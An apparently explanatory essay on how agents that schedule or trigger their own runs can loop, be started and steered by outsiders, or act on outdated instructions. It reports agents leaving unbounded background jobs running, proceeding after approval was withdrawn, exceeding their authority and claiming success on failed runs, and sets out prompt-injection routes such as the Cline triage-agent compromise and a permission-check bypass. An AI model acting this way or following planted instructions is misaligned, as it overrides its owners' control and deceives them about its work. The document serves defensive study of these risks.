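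Suppose the programmer leaves a session open in the background with the instruction "check the checkout logs every hour, and make sure this check keeps running". On the sixth day the agent deletes the task and creates an identical one with a new seven-day expiry. If it does this every six days for a year, it creates about 61 tasks and makes 8,760 checks. There is never more than one task at a time and none is older than six days, so neither the expiry nor the limit of 50 tasks stops the checks. The agent hasn't disobeyed anyone, because it was asked to keep the check running.

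Expiry also fails to stop the jobs in the doubling example, even if no job ever renews itself. When the oldest of the 50 jobs expires, the next job to fire schedules a new one in its place, so the family of jobs can continue indefinitely even though each job expires.

A limit that covers the family would have to pass from one job to the next. There are several ways to do that:

- **An inherited deadline.** A job created by a run expires no later than the job that created it. The programmer's check would then end after seven days unless he renewed it himself.
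- **A generation count.** Each new job records how many steps separate it from a person's request, and the scheduler refuses to go past a maximum. With a maximum of three and two new one-off runs from each run, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.
- **A shared budget.** The whole family draws on one allowance, say 100 runs, so the total cannot exceed 100 whatever *m* is.

The shared budget looks like the best of these because the others still allow rapid growth before the limit takes effect. But one faulty descendant can use up the budget and leave nothing for a useful job.

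Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a guide for developers building agents on its cloud platform, has examples with and without such a limit. The polling example schedules the next check whether or not the current one worked, so *m* is exactly 1 and the chain continues until something cancels it. The retry example passes an attempt number to each new run and stops at a maximum. The developer's code carries that number forward, but a model writing the next run's instruction could forget to include it, so the scheduler should keep the count.

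Cloudflare also shows an agent that sets a timer to destroy itself after 24 hours, which cancels everything it has scheduled. Another safeguard prevents duplicates: if a program tries to create a recurring schedule with the same timing, function and data as an existing one, the software returns the existing one. This works well for ordinary code, which repeats itself exactly, but a model might write "check for new photographs" on one run and "look for any new photos" on the next, and the software would treat these as two schedules.

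### Runs that trigger themselves

An agent can also create runs without a scheduling tool if its output sets off its own trigger, even when nobody has set up a loop. Suppose the refund agent emails a customer whose automatic reply says that she is away until Monday. Her reply reaches the complaints inbox and starts a run, the agent writes back, and her email software answers again. If her software answers every message, *m* is 1, and at two minutes per exchange the agent sends about 180 emails between 3 a.m. and 9 a.m.

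Most of these loops start from a trigger that is slightly too broad. A task that runs on every new comment will run on its own comments. An agent that sends the lead a nightly summary of complaints may start another run if the summary goes to the complaints address.

One way to stop an agent from triggering itself is to ignore events from its own account. This works for Cursor's agents, which comment on GitHub as `cursor`. Claude Code's cloud tasks act on GitHub under their owner's name, so a filter that excludes that account would also ignore comments the owner types. The filter also fails when two agents answer each other, because each ignores only its own comments. If neither had a filter and both answered every comment, the number of new comments would double each round.

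GitHub met this problem in its automation service, GitHub Actions, where events start *workflows*, which are developer-defined sets of steps. Each workflow run can use a built-in credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with this credential do not start another workflow. For example, if a workflow uses the credential to save new code, a second workflow that normally runs on new code does not start. In the terms used above, the rule sets *m* to zero.

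There are two exceptions. Events meant to start a workflow on request always start one. When a workflow opens, updates or reopens a pull request, GitHub prepares the resulting runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. This lets teams test code that an automation has proposed, while requiring a person to approve each round.

The rule depends on the credential, not on who or what is acting. A workflow that uses a personal access token, or the token of a separate GitHub app, can start other workflows and skip the approval. Developers have good reasons to want this, such as running every check automatically. But the protection also doesn't apply to an agent that uses a person's token, and people often give agents such tokens.

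One action can also start several runs. If a workflow responds to issues being opened and to issues being labelled, a new issue with two labels starts three runs, as GitHub points out. If each run used a personal token to open another issue with two labels, *m* would be 3 and generation five would contain 243 runs. Claude Code's cap of 30 starts an hour for each cloud task would slow such a loop but still allow 720 starts a day.

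### What agents with schedulers have done

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to get agents to misbehave. The agents had email, chat and their own servers. In one set of trials, the researchers tried to draw them into endless loops.

A researcher first tried the simplest approach, asking an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, but after about three minutes Ash decided that the files were stable and stopped. The researcher then asked it to record the time of its last check in a file and watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources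 and programs that would be hard to stop later. It still left the existing two running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In another trial, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They were still doing so after nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. The cost was small, at under 7,000 tokens a day, but the agents had also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux had created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

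The researchers asked for an endless conversation, so its length is not surprising. The background programs and Flux's job are better evidence because nobody asked for anything permanent. *Agents of Chaos* was designed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do.

By contrast, in the incident that prompted these trials, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had kept the exchange going by stepping in every few messages. Even someone watching closely may not be able to tell whether a loop is continuing without human help.

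Some agents stop too early without intervention. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents meant to work for tens of hours. Whenever the model reported that it had finished, which happened often, the software replied "Please don't stop" and told it to continue with whatever it wanted to do. The agents also became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops, but restarting the session every hour helped.

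These findings are compatible. A model may well stop when it has to act to continue, as in Claude Code's self-paced loop, but a program or recurring job it has started keeps running even after the model has stopped working on the task. On this evidence, letting a model create recurring jobs calls for more caution than letting it choose its next wake-up.

Stopping a task that an agent has started can also be unreliable. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the command-line versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. They found that a background task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a program instead of the program itself, so the agent may report that it has stopped a task while the program keeps running. They also found no built-in quotas on processes or tokens, though they based this finding mostly on documentation and analysis.

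Their tests with false times and dates are also relevant to self-scheduling, because an agent that schedules a run for Friday has to know what day it is. All three agents accepted a false time from a tool, in 15 out of 15 runs. A false date in a note had no effect in any of 30 runs, because the agents could check the computer's clock. The tasks involved an expiring certificate and a ban on releasing code, so they don't show how often a false time would make an agent schedule a run for the wrong time.

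Nobody seems to have published a value of *m* for any of these products, or tested whether agents renew expiring jobs without being asked. The companies set limits but don't report how often users reach them. They could measure *m* from their own records if each job stored which run had created it. *Synergy* (2026), a proposed agent design, turns each scheduled item into an ordinary session with its own trace when the item starts. Measuring *m* would also require the trace to identify the run that scheduled the item.

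## Outside senders who start and influence runs

Anyone who writes to a public inbox can start the agent connected to it, whereas an agent that schedules its own runs begins with something its owner set up. The shop prints its complaints address on every invoice, so any customer can start the refund agent at 3 a.m. and decide what it reads. Software projects can receive similar messages through their *issue trackers*, lists where users report bugs. On a public GitHub repository, anyone with a free account can usually add an issue or comment on one, and either action can start an agent.

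### Starting, informing and instructing

Even an empty email influences the agent a little, because it starts a run. The shop pays for that run, which may also use up an allowance that somebody else needs. Claude Code drops GitHub events above its hourly cap, so a stranger who opens 30 pull requests in an hour could prevent the agent from reviewing a colleague's pull request.

A sender has more influence when they supply facts. The agent accepted the customer's claim that his mug arrived cracked and refunded him $18. If he lied, the agent was wrong about the mug but still followed the lead's instruction to refund people who report small problems.

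A sender has the most influence when the agent treats their text as an instruction. Suppose a complaint ends by asking for a copy of the shop's customer list, and the agent sends one. The lead never asked for that, so the customer has in effect taken over her role. This is *prompt injection*, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a third party misleading the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation.

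A customer's email can influence a run because the model receives it and the saved instruction as one stretch of text. Willison (2025) argues in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that models cannot take into account where each piece of text came from while processing it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker influence a run without starting it. The attacker sent an email, which Copilot processed only when the user later asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it.

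Most agents would be useless if they ignored everything outsiders write, so the difficulty is separating facts from instructions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can only learn the file's name from its search results, so untrusted text has to supply part of the action. If the results also contain an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would add a recipient the user never chose. On this view, outside text may supply details needed for the user's task but may not expand the task.

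At the shop, an order number supplies a detail the refund task needs, while a request to pay the money to a different card expands the task. This rule does not stop dishonest customers, because a lie about a cracked mug also only supplies a detail.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had more than five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a second agent to sort and answer new issues in Cline's public repository. They used Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automation service. By default, only people who can change a repository can start this action. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed that restriction, so any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. They also let the agent run commands on its host machine.

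The agent's GitHub access let it read the code and edit issues, but not change the code or publish anything. However, it shared stored files with the job that released Cline's nightly version, and that job held the credentials for publishing to the public. Someone who got the agent to follow their instructions could use those files to reach those credentials, which the agent itself had not been given.

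The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up with two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive but received only a ticket number, according to his *Clinejection* (2026). He published a warning on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Any GitHub user could have started the agent during the 50 days before its removal.

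Removing the agent did not cancel any credentials someone had already taken. Cline began replacing them, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. It then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed token, which still worked. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

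At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads by then. Fewer people were probably affected, because automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly.

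Cline described the impact as low, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith, whose company StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, considered its secret installation dangerous because the program keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer. Nobody has reported serious harm from the release, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

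It is less certain how that person got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. The route certainly existed. When Khan tried the first part of it on his own copy of the repository, the agent followed his planted text in every test. The evidence that a stranger's issue led to the February release is strong but circumstantial.

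Cline has since removed its AI triage agents and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to execute commands. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

### A check that let strangers through

Cline had switched off the restriction on who could start its agent. In January 2026, the restriction could also be bypassed in projects that left it on, as *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explained on 1 June. The action normally checked whether the account behind an event could change the repository, but it skipped this check for every GitHub app, apparently on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. Anyone can register an app and use it to open issues on public repositories that have never installed it.

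Anthropic ran a similar agent on the repository that holds the action's own code. An outsider could have used that agent to alter the action and so reach every project that relied on it. RyotaK, of the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. RyotaK mentions real attacks on similar configurations, including Cline's, but none that used this flaw.

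RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example issue-triage agent let anyone start it. Anthropic's documentation called that setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions. Many projects copied the example anyway. It worked as soon as someone pasted it in, so a warning on another page offered little protection.

An agent can read a stranger's words even when its list of trusted senders is correct. Suppose a trusted programmer opens an issue and somebody else edits it before the agent reads it. The software has checked the programmer, but the agent reads the edited text. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments that anyone edits after the trigger fires. This kind of mistake is easy to repeat, though. Sood reports in *Claude Code Action Bug* that in a later version, the permission check and the filter on late comments applied to different events.

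On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the action could expose a project's secrets when the agent read untrusted issues and comments. By then, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. RyotaK recommends not letting strangers start the action at all.

### False posts and OpenClaw's background checks

An outsider may be able to influence an agent without getting it to follow any instructions. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary misinformation was enough to do this.

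They used the version of OpenClaw released on 24 January 2026. Its "heartbeat" feature regularly woke the agent on a timer to check sources such as email and news feeds. Outsiders could not choose when this happened. But the agent checked these sources in the same conversation its owner typed in, and if it found nothing worth reporting, the owner saw nothing. Something the agent read at 3 a.m. could therefore affect its answer at 9 a.m. without the owner knowing it had read anything.

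The researchers built an isolated copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts there. They chose a social network because an attacker has to send an email to a particular victim, whereas a post can reach any agent that happens to browse the site. The posts covered three kinds of decision, with three cases of each:

- **Software security.** The post recommended a version of a real package that had a known security flaw.
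- **Finance.** The post promoted the riskier of two invented financial services.
- **Academic references.** The post discussed a paper that did not exist.

None of the posts contained instructions for the agents. After an agent read a post, its user asked for help with a related decision. The researchers counted an agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated the invented paper as real. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers gave them five different personalities.

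| What the agent had read | Claim saved to long-term memory | Misled, without web search | Misled, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false post, same conversation | Not measured | 17–61%, depending on personality | 11–61% |
| One false post, new conversation | 91% | 76% | 42% |
| One false post among 20, new conversation | 29% | 18% | 11% |

In the first row, the agent told to be skeptical did best and the one told to be bold did worst. These figures come from posts that seemed to be by a moderator and had only approving comments. The comments had more effect than the moderator's status, which is discouraging because anyone can open several accounts and use them to approve their own posts.

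The two lower rows describe the case most favourable to the attacker, in which the user asked the agent to review the whole session and save any useful findings. When the user did not ask it to save anything, the agent saved none of the false claims, and none affected a later conversation. With milder requests and one false post among 20, the agent was misled in 4% to 11% of runs without web search. The number of runs is also small. The percentages fit 45 runs per setting, in which case 18% would be eight runs.

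The bottom row is probably the closest to ordinary use, and it is far from the 91% and 76% in the researchers' summary. It is still worrying, because the post didn't ask the agent to do anything, so a defence that looks for hidden commands would have found none.

The design that Zhang and colleagues criticised is still OpenClaw's default, although the software has changed since then. A fix proposed on 16 February removed uneventful checks from the conversation record. In March OpenClaw added an option to start each check in a fresh session, which also reduced the tokens used per check from about 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. It has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary automation jobs. According to OpenClaw, a new installation still sets up a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation unless the owner chooses a separate session. The rates that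 Zhang and colleagues reported may not apply to the current software or to models stronger than Haiku 4.5.

### What each defence can stop

| Defence | Strangers starting runs | False facts | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed senders | Stops most | Stops some | Stops some |
| Label marking text as untrusted | No effect | Little effect | Makes obedience less likely |
| Narrow tools | No effect | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

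**Sender lists** suit a programming team, which can usually wait for a colleague to start its agents, but not a complaints inbox, which is meant to receive messages from strangers. The shop could accept messages only from addresses on recent orders. That would keep out people who have never bought anything, but customers could still lie in their messages.

A team can also let outsiders write the text an agent reads but control when the agent runs. Anthropic suggests a task that starts only when a maintainer adds a certain label to a pull request. The maintainer can then read the pull request before the agent does, although someone with 40 pull requests to label may not read them closely.

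Cursor refuses most pull requests that come from a *fork*, a separate copy of a repository where outside contributors usually prepare their changes. Cursor says that running external code with the repository's permissions "isn't safe". It makes an exception for pull requests that someone has already merged, since a person with access has accepted the change. Otherwise, someone has to copy the branch into the main repository first. This keeps out strangers' code, but it also excludes the contributors whose work a small project might most want help reviewing. It doesn't keep out all strangers' text, because Cursor's agents can also start when someone comments on an issue, and its guide describes no similar refusal for comments.

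**Labels** mark outside text that an agent has to receive. OpenClaw passed incoming emails to its agent as trusted prompts until a code change marked them as external content. Claude Code's untrusted label covers both the text of an alert and anything the owner adds when pressing "Run now".

The wording of the saved instruction can easily weaken this protection. "Investigate the alert in the payload" lets the agent use the alert as evidence, whereas "do what the payload asks" gives the sender most of the owner's power. The label also covers only text that arrives with the trigger. If the agent opens an issue linked in the alert, the issue's text is not labeled, and Anthropic says such material "keeps its normal handling".

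The model may also ignore a label, and Anthropic's guide does not report how often that happens. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it. One attack email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 read like a routine message from a colleague and worked in 50% of tests.

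Newer defences do much better in tests. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, published in August 2026, proposes a system called SARA that lets the agent read everything but checks its actions. SARA keeps a record of outside text that suggests an action. Before the agent does something with a real effect, SARA checks whether the user's request and the results of earlier authorized steps support it. An outsider's suggestion does not count as support. In four main test settings, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

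That is a large improvement, but a sender who can start runs can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.63% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17% after 30 attempts and 68% after 180. Claude Code's limit of 30 starts an hour for each task would allow 180 between 3 a.m. and 9 a.m. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, and a message that fails once may fail every time. A cap on starts limits the number of attempts, so it is a security measure as well as a way to control costs.

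SARA was also designed for a user who makes a particular request. A broad instruction like "Refund small ones" would authorize a refund for any customer with a believable story. SARA also clears its records when a task ends, so if an agent saved a stranger's suggestion in its notes during one run, SARA might be unable to trace where it came from in the next.

**Narrow tools** limit the damage even when the agent is fooled. OpenAI recommends designing the system so that a successful attack can do little harm, and compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose software limits how much they can refund. Suppose the shop's refund tool pays only the original card, once per order and never more than $20, and the agent has no access to the customer list. A customer who plants an instruction then gets no more than one who successfully lies to the agent. The shop still needs a nightly limit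 on total refunds, because 100 successful messages about 100 orders would cost it up to $2,000.

Cline's agent shows how hard it can be to tell whether tools are narrow. Nothing in its short list of GitHub permissions pointed to the publishing credentials. Even permission to edit issues, which sounds harmless, let a stranger change what a trusted colleague had written.

### The comparison with receptionists

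Receptionists and mail clerks also routinely act on messages from strangers, and businesses have long managed this risk. OpenAI made a similar comparison in December 2025, writing that prompt injection, like scams on people, would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison misleading.

A clerk can't check a false claim, such as that a mug arrived cracked, any better than an agent can. In November 2026, Schneier blogged about a recent case in which attackers used a fake booking request to get into a luxury hotel's reservations inbox, then copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. He argued that telling staff not to click on links is useless when their job is to answer strangers' emails. Telling an agent to be suspicious of complaints is equally useless.

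The comparison is weaker for instructions. A clerk who opens a customer's letter knows that it does not come from her manager, however official it sounds. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes several defences that a drive-through worker has against someone who demands the contents of the cash drawer: instinct, social norms, training, and a reflex to stop and ask when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan admit that these fail too, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

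Schneier and Raghavan also say that models fall for tricks that would not fool a third-grader, which now seems too harsh as a general description. OpenAI reports that crude attacks have become less effective and that the best ones resemble the scams that work on people. In February 2026 a Claude-based code reviewer detected and refused instructions that an automated attacker had planted in a file, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. But in Khan's tests that same winter on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude followed the planted text every time. This inconsistency is a reason to hesitate before letting a model handle outside messages unsupervised.

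Repeated attempts also help an attacker more against an agent than against a person. A receptionist who gets three odd letters in one morning will probably mention it to someone, but an agent that starts a fresh session for each email sees only one email per session. A message that fools one agent may also work on thousands of others that use the same model, whereas a con artist has to persuade each receptionist separately.

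Much of an office's protection doesn't depend on the receptionist's judgement, however, and a business can copy that part. Schneier and Raghavan recommend that a drive-through agent handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager. The shop's agent could likewise pay straightforward refund requests within its limits and leave anything unusual for the lead. Those unusual emails would wait until nine, as every email sent at 3 a.m. did before the shop had an agent.

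## How saved instructions go out of date

An agent can do the wrong thing because its instruction is old, even if no outsider has fooled it. If the support lead leaves the refund agent on for a year, it will get the same instruction on every run, whatever has happened in the meantime.

### Four causes

**The world changes.** Suppose the lead also tells the agent to refund customers whose parcels take more than five days. In November the shop moves to a cheaper courier that normally takes seven. The agent now refunds nearly everyone who writes to ask where their parcel is.

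The best evidence on how often this happens comes from coding agents, because researchers can compare developers' instruction files with the code they describe. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports apparent references to deleted code in 23.0% of 356 public repositories, though only 32 of the 50 references that one author checked by hand were genuine. Ghimire and Damian (2026) estimate in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* that only 2.2% of the file and folder references in such instructions are real errors. Developers fixed 61% of the references that went stale, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. But those developers kept the instructions beside the code, whereas the shop's instruction is in an automation's settings, where whoever changes the courier is unlikely to see it.

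**The configurer's wishes change.** The warehouse is full of mugs, so the lead decides she would rather send a new one than refund $18. She tells her colleagues at a meeting but forgets to update the agent's instructions. The inbox, the payment system and the model haven't changed, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

**The model or the tools change.** By default, a scheduled job in Hermes Agent runs on the user's main model at the time the job fires. If the user switches on Tuesday to a cheaper model for chatting, Wednesday's 3 a.m. job will use it too. According to Nous Research, the user can prevent this by pinning the job to one model or setting a separate default for all scheduled jobs.

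Upgrading to a better model can still break a job. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested upgrades to commercial models and found that results got reliably worse on up to 8.3% of test items when the overall score improved. Pinning the job to one model version prevents this only until the provider retires that version.

**An event fits the rule's words but not its purpose.** The programmer's alert task starts when more than 50 checkouts fail within five minutes. One night a colleague tests the checkout with hundreds of fake cards, which all fail, as they should. The alert fires, and the agent looks for a bug that does not exist. This could have happened even on the day the programmer wrote the rule.

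### An illustrative model of decay

The lead's original instruction depends on at least five assumptions:

- The inbox receives complaints only from real customers.
- The shop prefers refunds to replacements.
- Her idea of a small refund has not changed.
- The refund tool pays the original card.
- The model interprets "small" as she does.

As an illustration, suppose that each assumption fails independently at a constant rate λ. The chance that one of them still holds after time *t* is e^(−λt). The chance that all *k* of them hold is the product of *k* such terms:

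*P* = e^(−kλt)

If each assumption fails once in two years on average, λ is 0.5 per year. After six months the exponent is −(5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = −1.25, so *P*, the chance that all five assumptions still hold, is about 29%. Each assumption on its own still has a 78% chance of holding.

Readers can use the model to compare review intervals. The last column of the table assumes that every review finds and repairs every failed assumption.

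| Time between reviews | Chance that all five hold just before a review | Share of the time that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 81% | 90% |
| Three months | 54% | 74% |
| Six months | 29% | 57% |
| One year | 8% | 37% |

Since *k* and *t* are multiplied together, halving the number of assumptions helps as much as halving the interval. The lead could state the maximum amount and the choice between refund and replacement in the shop's refund policy, and have the agent read the current version on each run. That would remove two or three assumptions from the instruction, as long as someone keeps the policy up to date. With three assumptions left, the six-month figure rises from 29% to 47%.

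A new payment company could break several assumptions at once, and when failures come together like this, the instruction stays sound for longer than the model's formula predicts. The model also starts with every assumption true, but when Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke 18% of the rules on the day developers wrote them. The model counts harmless failures as much as serious ones, and it doesn't fit the fake-card test, which depends on which events occur, not on the instruction's age.

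The constant rate is doubtful too. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 medical recommendations until their publishers updated or withdrew them. The median lifespan was 739 days. With that median and a constant rate, a quarter of the recommendations would have ended by day 307 and three quarters by day 1,478. The actual figures were 332 and 781 days. The early figure fits well, but about a quarter of the recommendations ended between days 739 and 781, perhaps because publishers revised many at once. These lifespans also run until someone changed the advice, which may be long after it became wrong.

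Without a measured λ for saved instructions, the model can show that monthly reviews are better than yearly ones, but not whether the monthly reviews are worth the lead's time.

### Whether the agent will notice

A cron job would keep refunding parcels from the slower courier indefinitely. An AI agent might read the courier's delivery times, infer that the five-day rule no longer makes sense, and ask the lead what to do. If agents do this reliably, old instructions matter much less than the model suggests.

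For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each added a feature to every project twice. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs 86.2% of its choices still followed the outdated file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

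Claude Code noticed the problem and followed the old instruction anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Training teaches models to give tool output less weight, which helps protect them from prompt injection. After they added one sentence telling the agents to follow existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, the share of choices matching the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source. If the code had been wrong instead, the same sentence would presumably have made the agents copy its mistakes.

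Agents are worse at noticing changes in tools they have used before. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a task and then on a similar one after an unannounced change to the tool, such as a calendar's "attendees" field being renamed "guests". Even when the tool's description listed the new field, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 49% of the time, while agents new to the task nearly always succeeded. Where the documentation was complete, the experienced agents reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

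Announcing the update raised the agents' success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back what the service had stored and correct any mistakes raised it to 91%, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. A scheduled agent that starts each run without notes or earlier conversations should avoid this particular problem.

Working out that a person's plans have changed is harder still. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work, later mentions a broken leg, and then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model tested handled such cases correctly 55.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the cyclist had at least mentioned the broken leg. The lead never told the agent that she now prefers replacements, so it has no evidence of the change.

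### Approvals that end during a run

Facts can also change while the agent is working. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent wrongly answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what happens when an agent's permission changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks that involved changing records on local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and others had a tool for checking the current status.

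The table shows how many runs completed the task without valid permission. Each count is out of 36 unless another total is given. The table excludes the Fable runs that Anthropic's API refused.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
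| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because they could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with the tools they had. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without permission in 8 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but most did not go looking for changes. GPT-5.6 Sol did check the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12.

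Santos-Grueiro then had the service check the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as the change. No unauthorized change got through, which is unsurprising because the service enforced the same rule that the study used for scoring. A more informative test compared different checks when the approval and the record belonged to separate services. An ordinary recheck just before the change caught approvals that had already ended but missed those that ended between the recheck and the change. A single-use permission for that exact change, which the service used up as it made the change, prevented unauthorized changes in both cases.

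An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another test, all five models requested two changes to a support ticket at once, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, which the second approval did not cover. Without the extra check, the software made both changes.

A blocked agent can sometimes still do useful work. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the fixes after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. Without a check that the approval was still valid, the models published to the live system in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a separate test system, as their instructions allowed.

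However, the check has to cover the right facts. Santos-Grueiro describes a flaw in OpenClaw, since fixed, in which an approval to run a script remained valid after someone rewrote the script, so the same command now did something else.

In these experiments the permission changed within a single run, but a saved instruction may lose its authority weeks before it fires. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that existing benchmarks rarely test whether an agent is still authorized to act on a trigger. Checking permission at the moment of action should help in both cases, but only if someone has recorded the change. The lead's new preference for replacements, for example, isn't in any system that the payment company could check.

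### Standing settings and current instructions

A saved instruction can also conflict with a newer one. Suppose a saved instruction tells the agent to refund small complaints, but on Monday the lead tells it to make no refunds that week. If a complaint arrives at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, the agent should probably follow the newer instruction. But if the saved instruction sets a $20 limit and the newer message is "sort everyone out tonight", the agent should probably keep to the limit.

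In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) include such conflicts in AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. They tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

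The tasks include 14 kinds of pressure, among them a conflict between a standing setting and a current instruction, an expired instruction that still seems to apply, and a tool that no longer works as documented. The researchers don't give a separate rate for each kind, so 19.2% isn't necessarily the rate for conflicting instructions. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). The ordinary pressures also included some that are unrelated to an instruction's age, such as inconvenience and vague wording.

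The benchmark also tests whether agents ask when they are unsure. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may have helped, or the agents may have been more cautious in the runs where they asked. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, it asked only after exceeding it.

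The simulated user in these tests was also always available to answer. At 3 a.m. the lead is asleep, so asking her helps only if the agent holds off on the refund until she replies.

### Expiry dates, checks at firing and reconfirmation

An **expiry date** limits how long an outdated instruction can do harm, but it also stops instructions that are still sound. In the illustration, all five assumptions would still hold in 29% of the instructions that a six-month expiry switched off.

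People may not act on a warning before the deadline. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied when open-source developers replaced AI models that providers were retiring. With Anthropic's notice periods of 60 to 114 days, 89% of the replacements came after the shutdown. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, the figure was 13%, although that is only one case, and replacing the service took more planning than changing a model's name. Across all three providers in the study, only about 40% of the late replacements repaired something that had broken.

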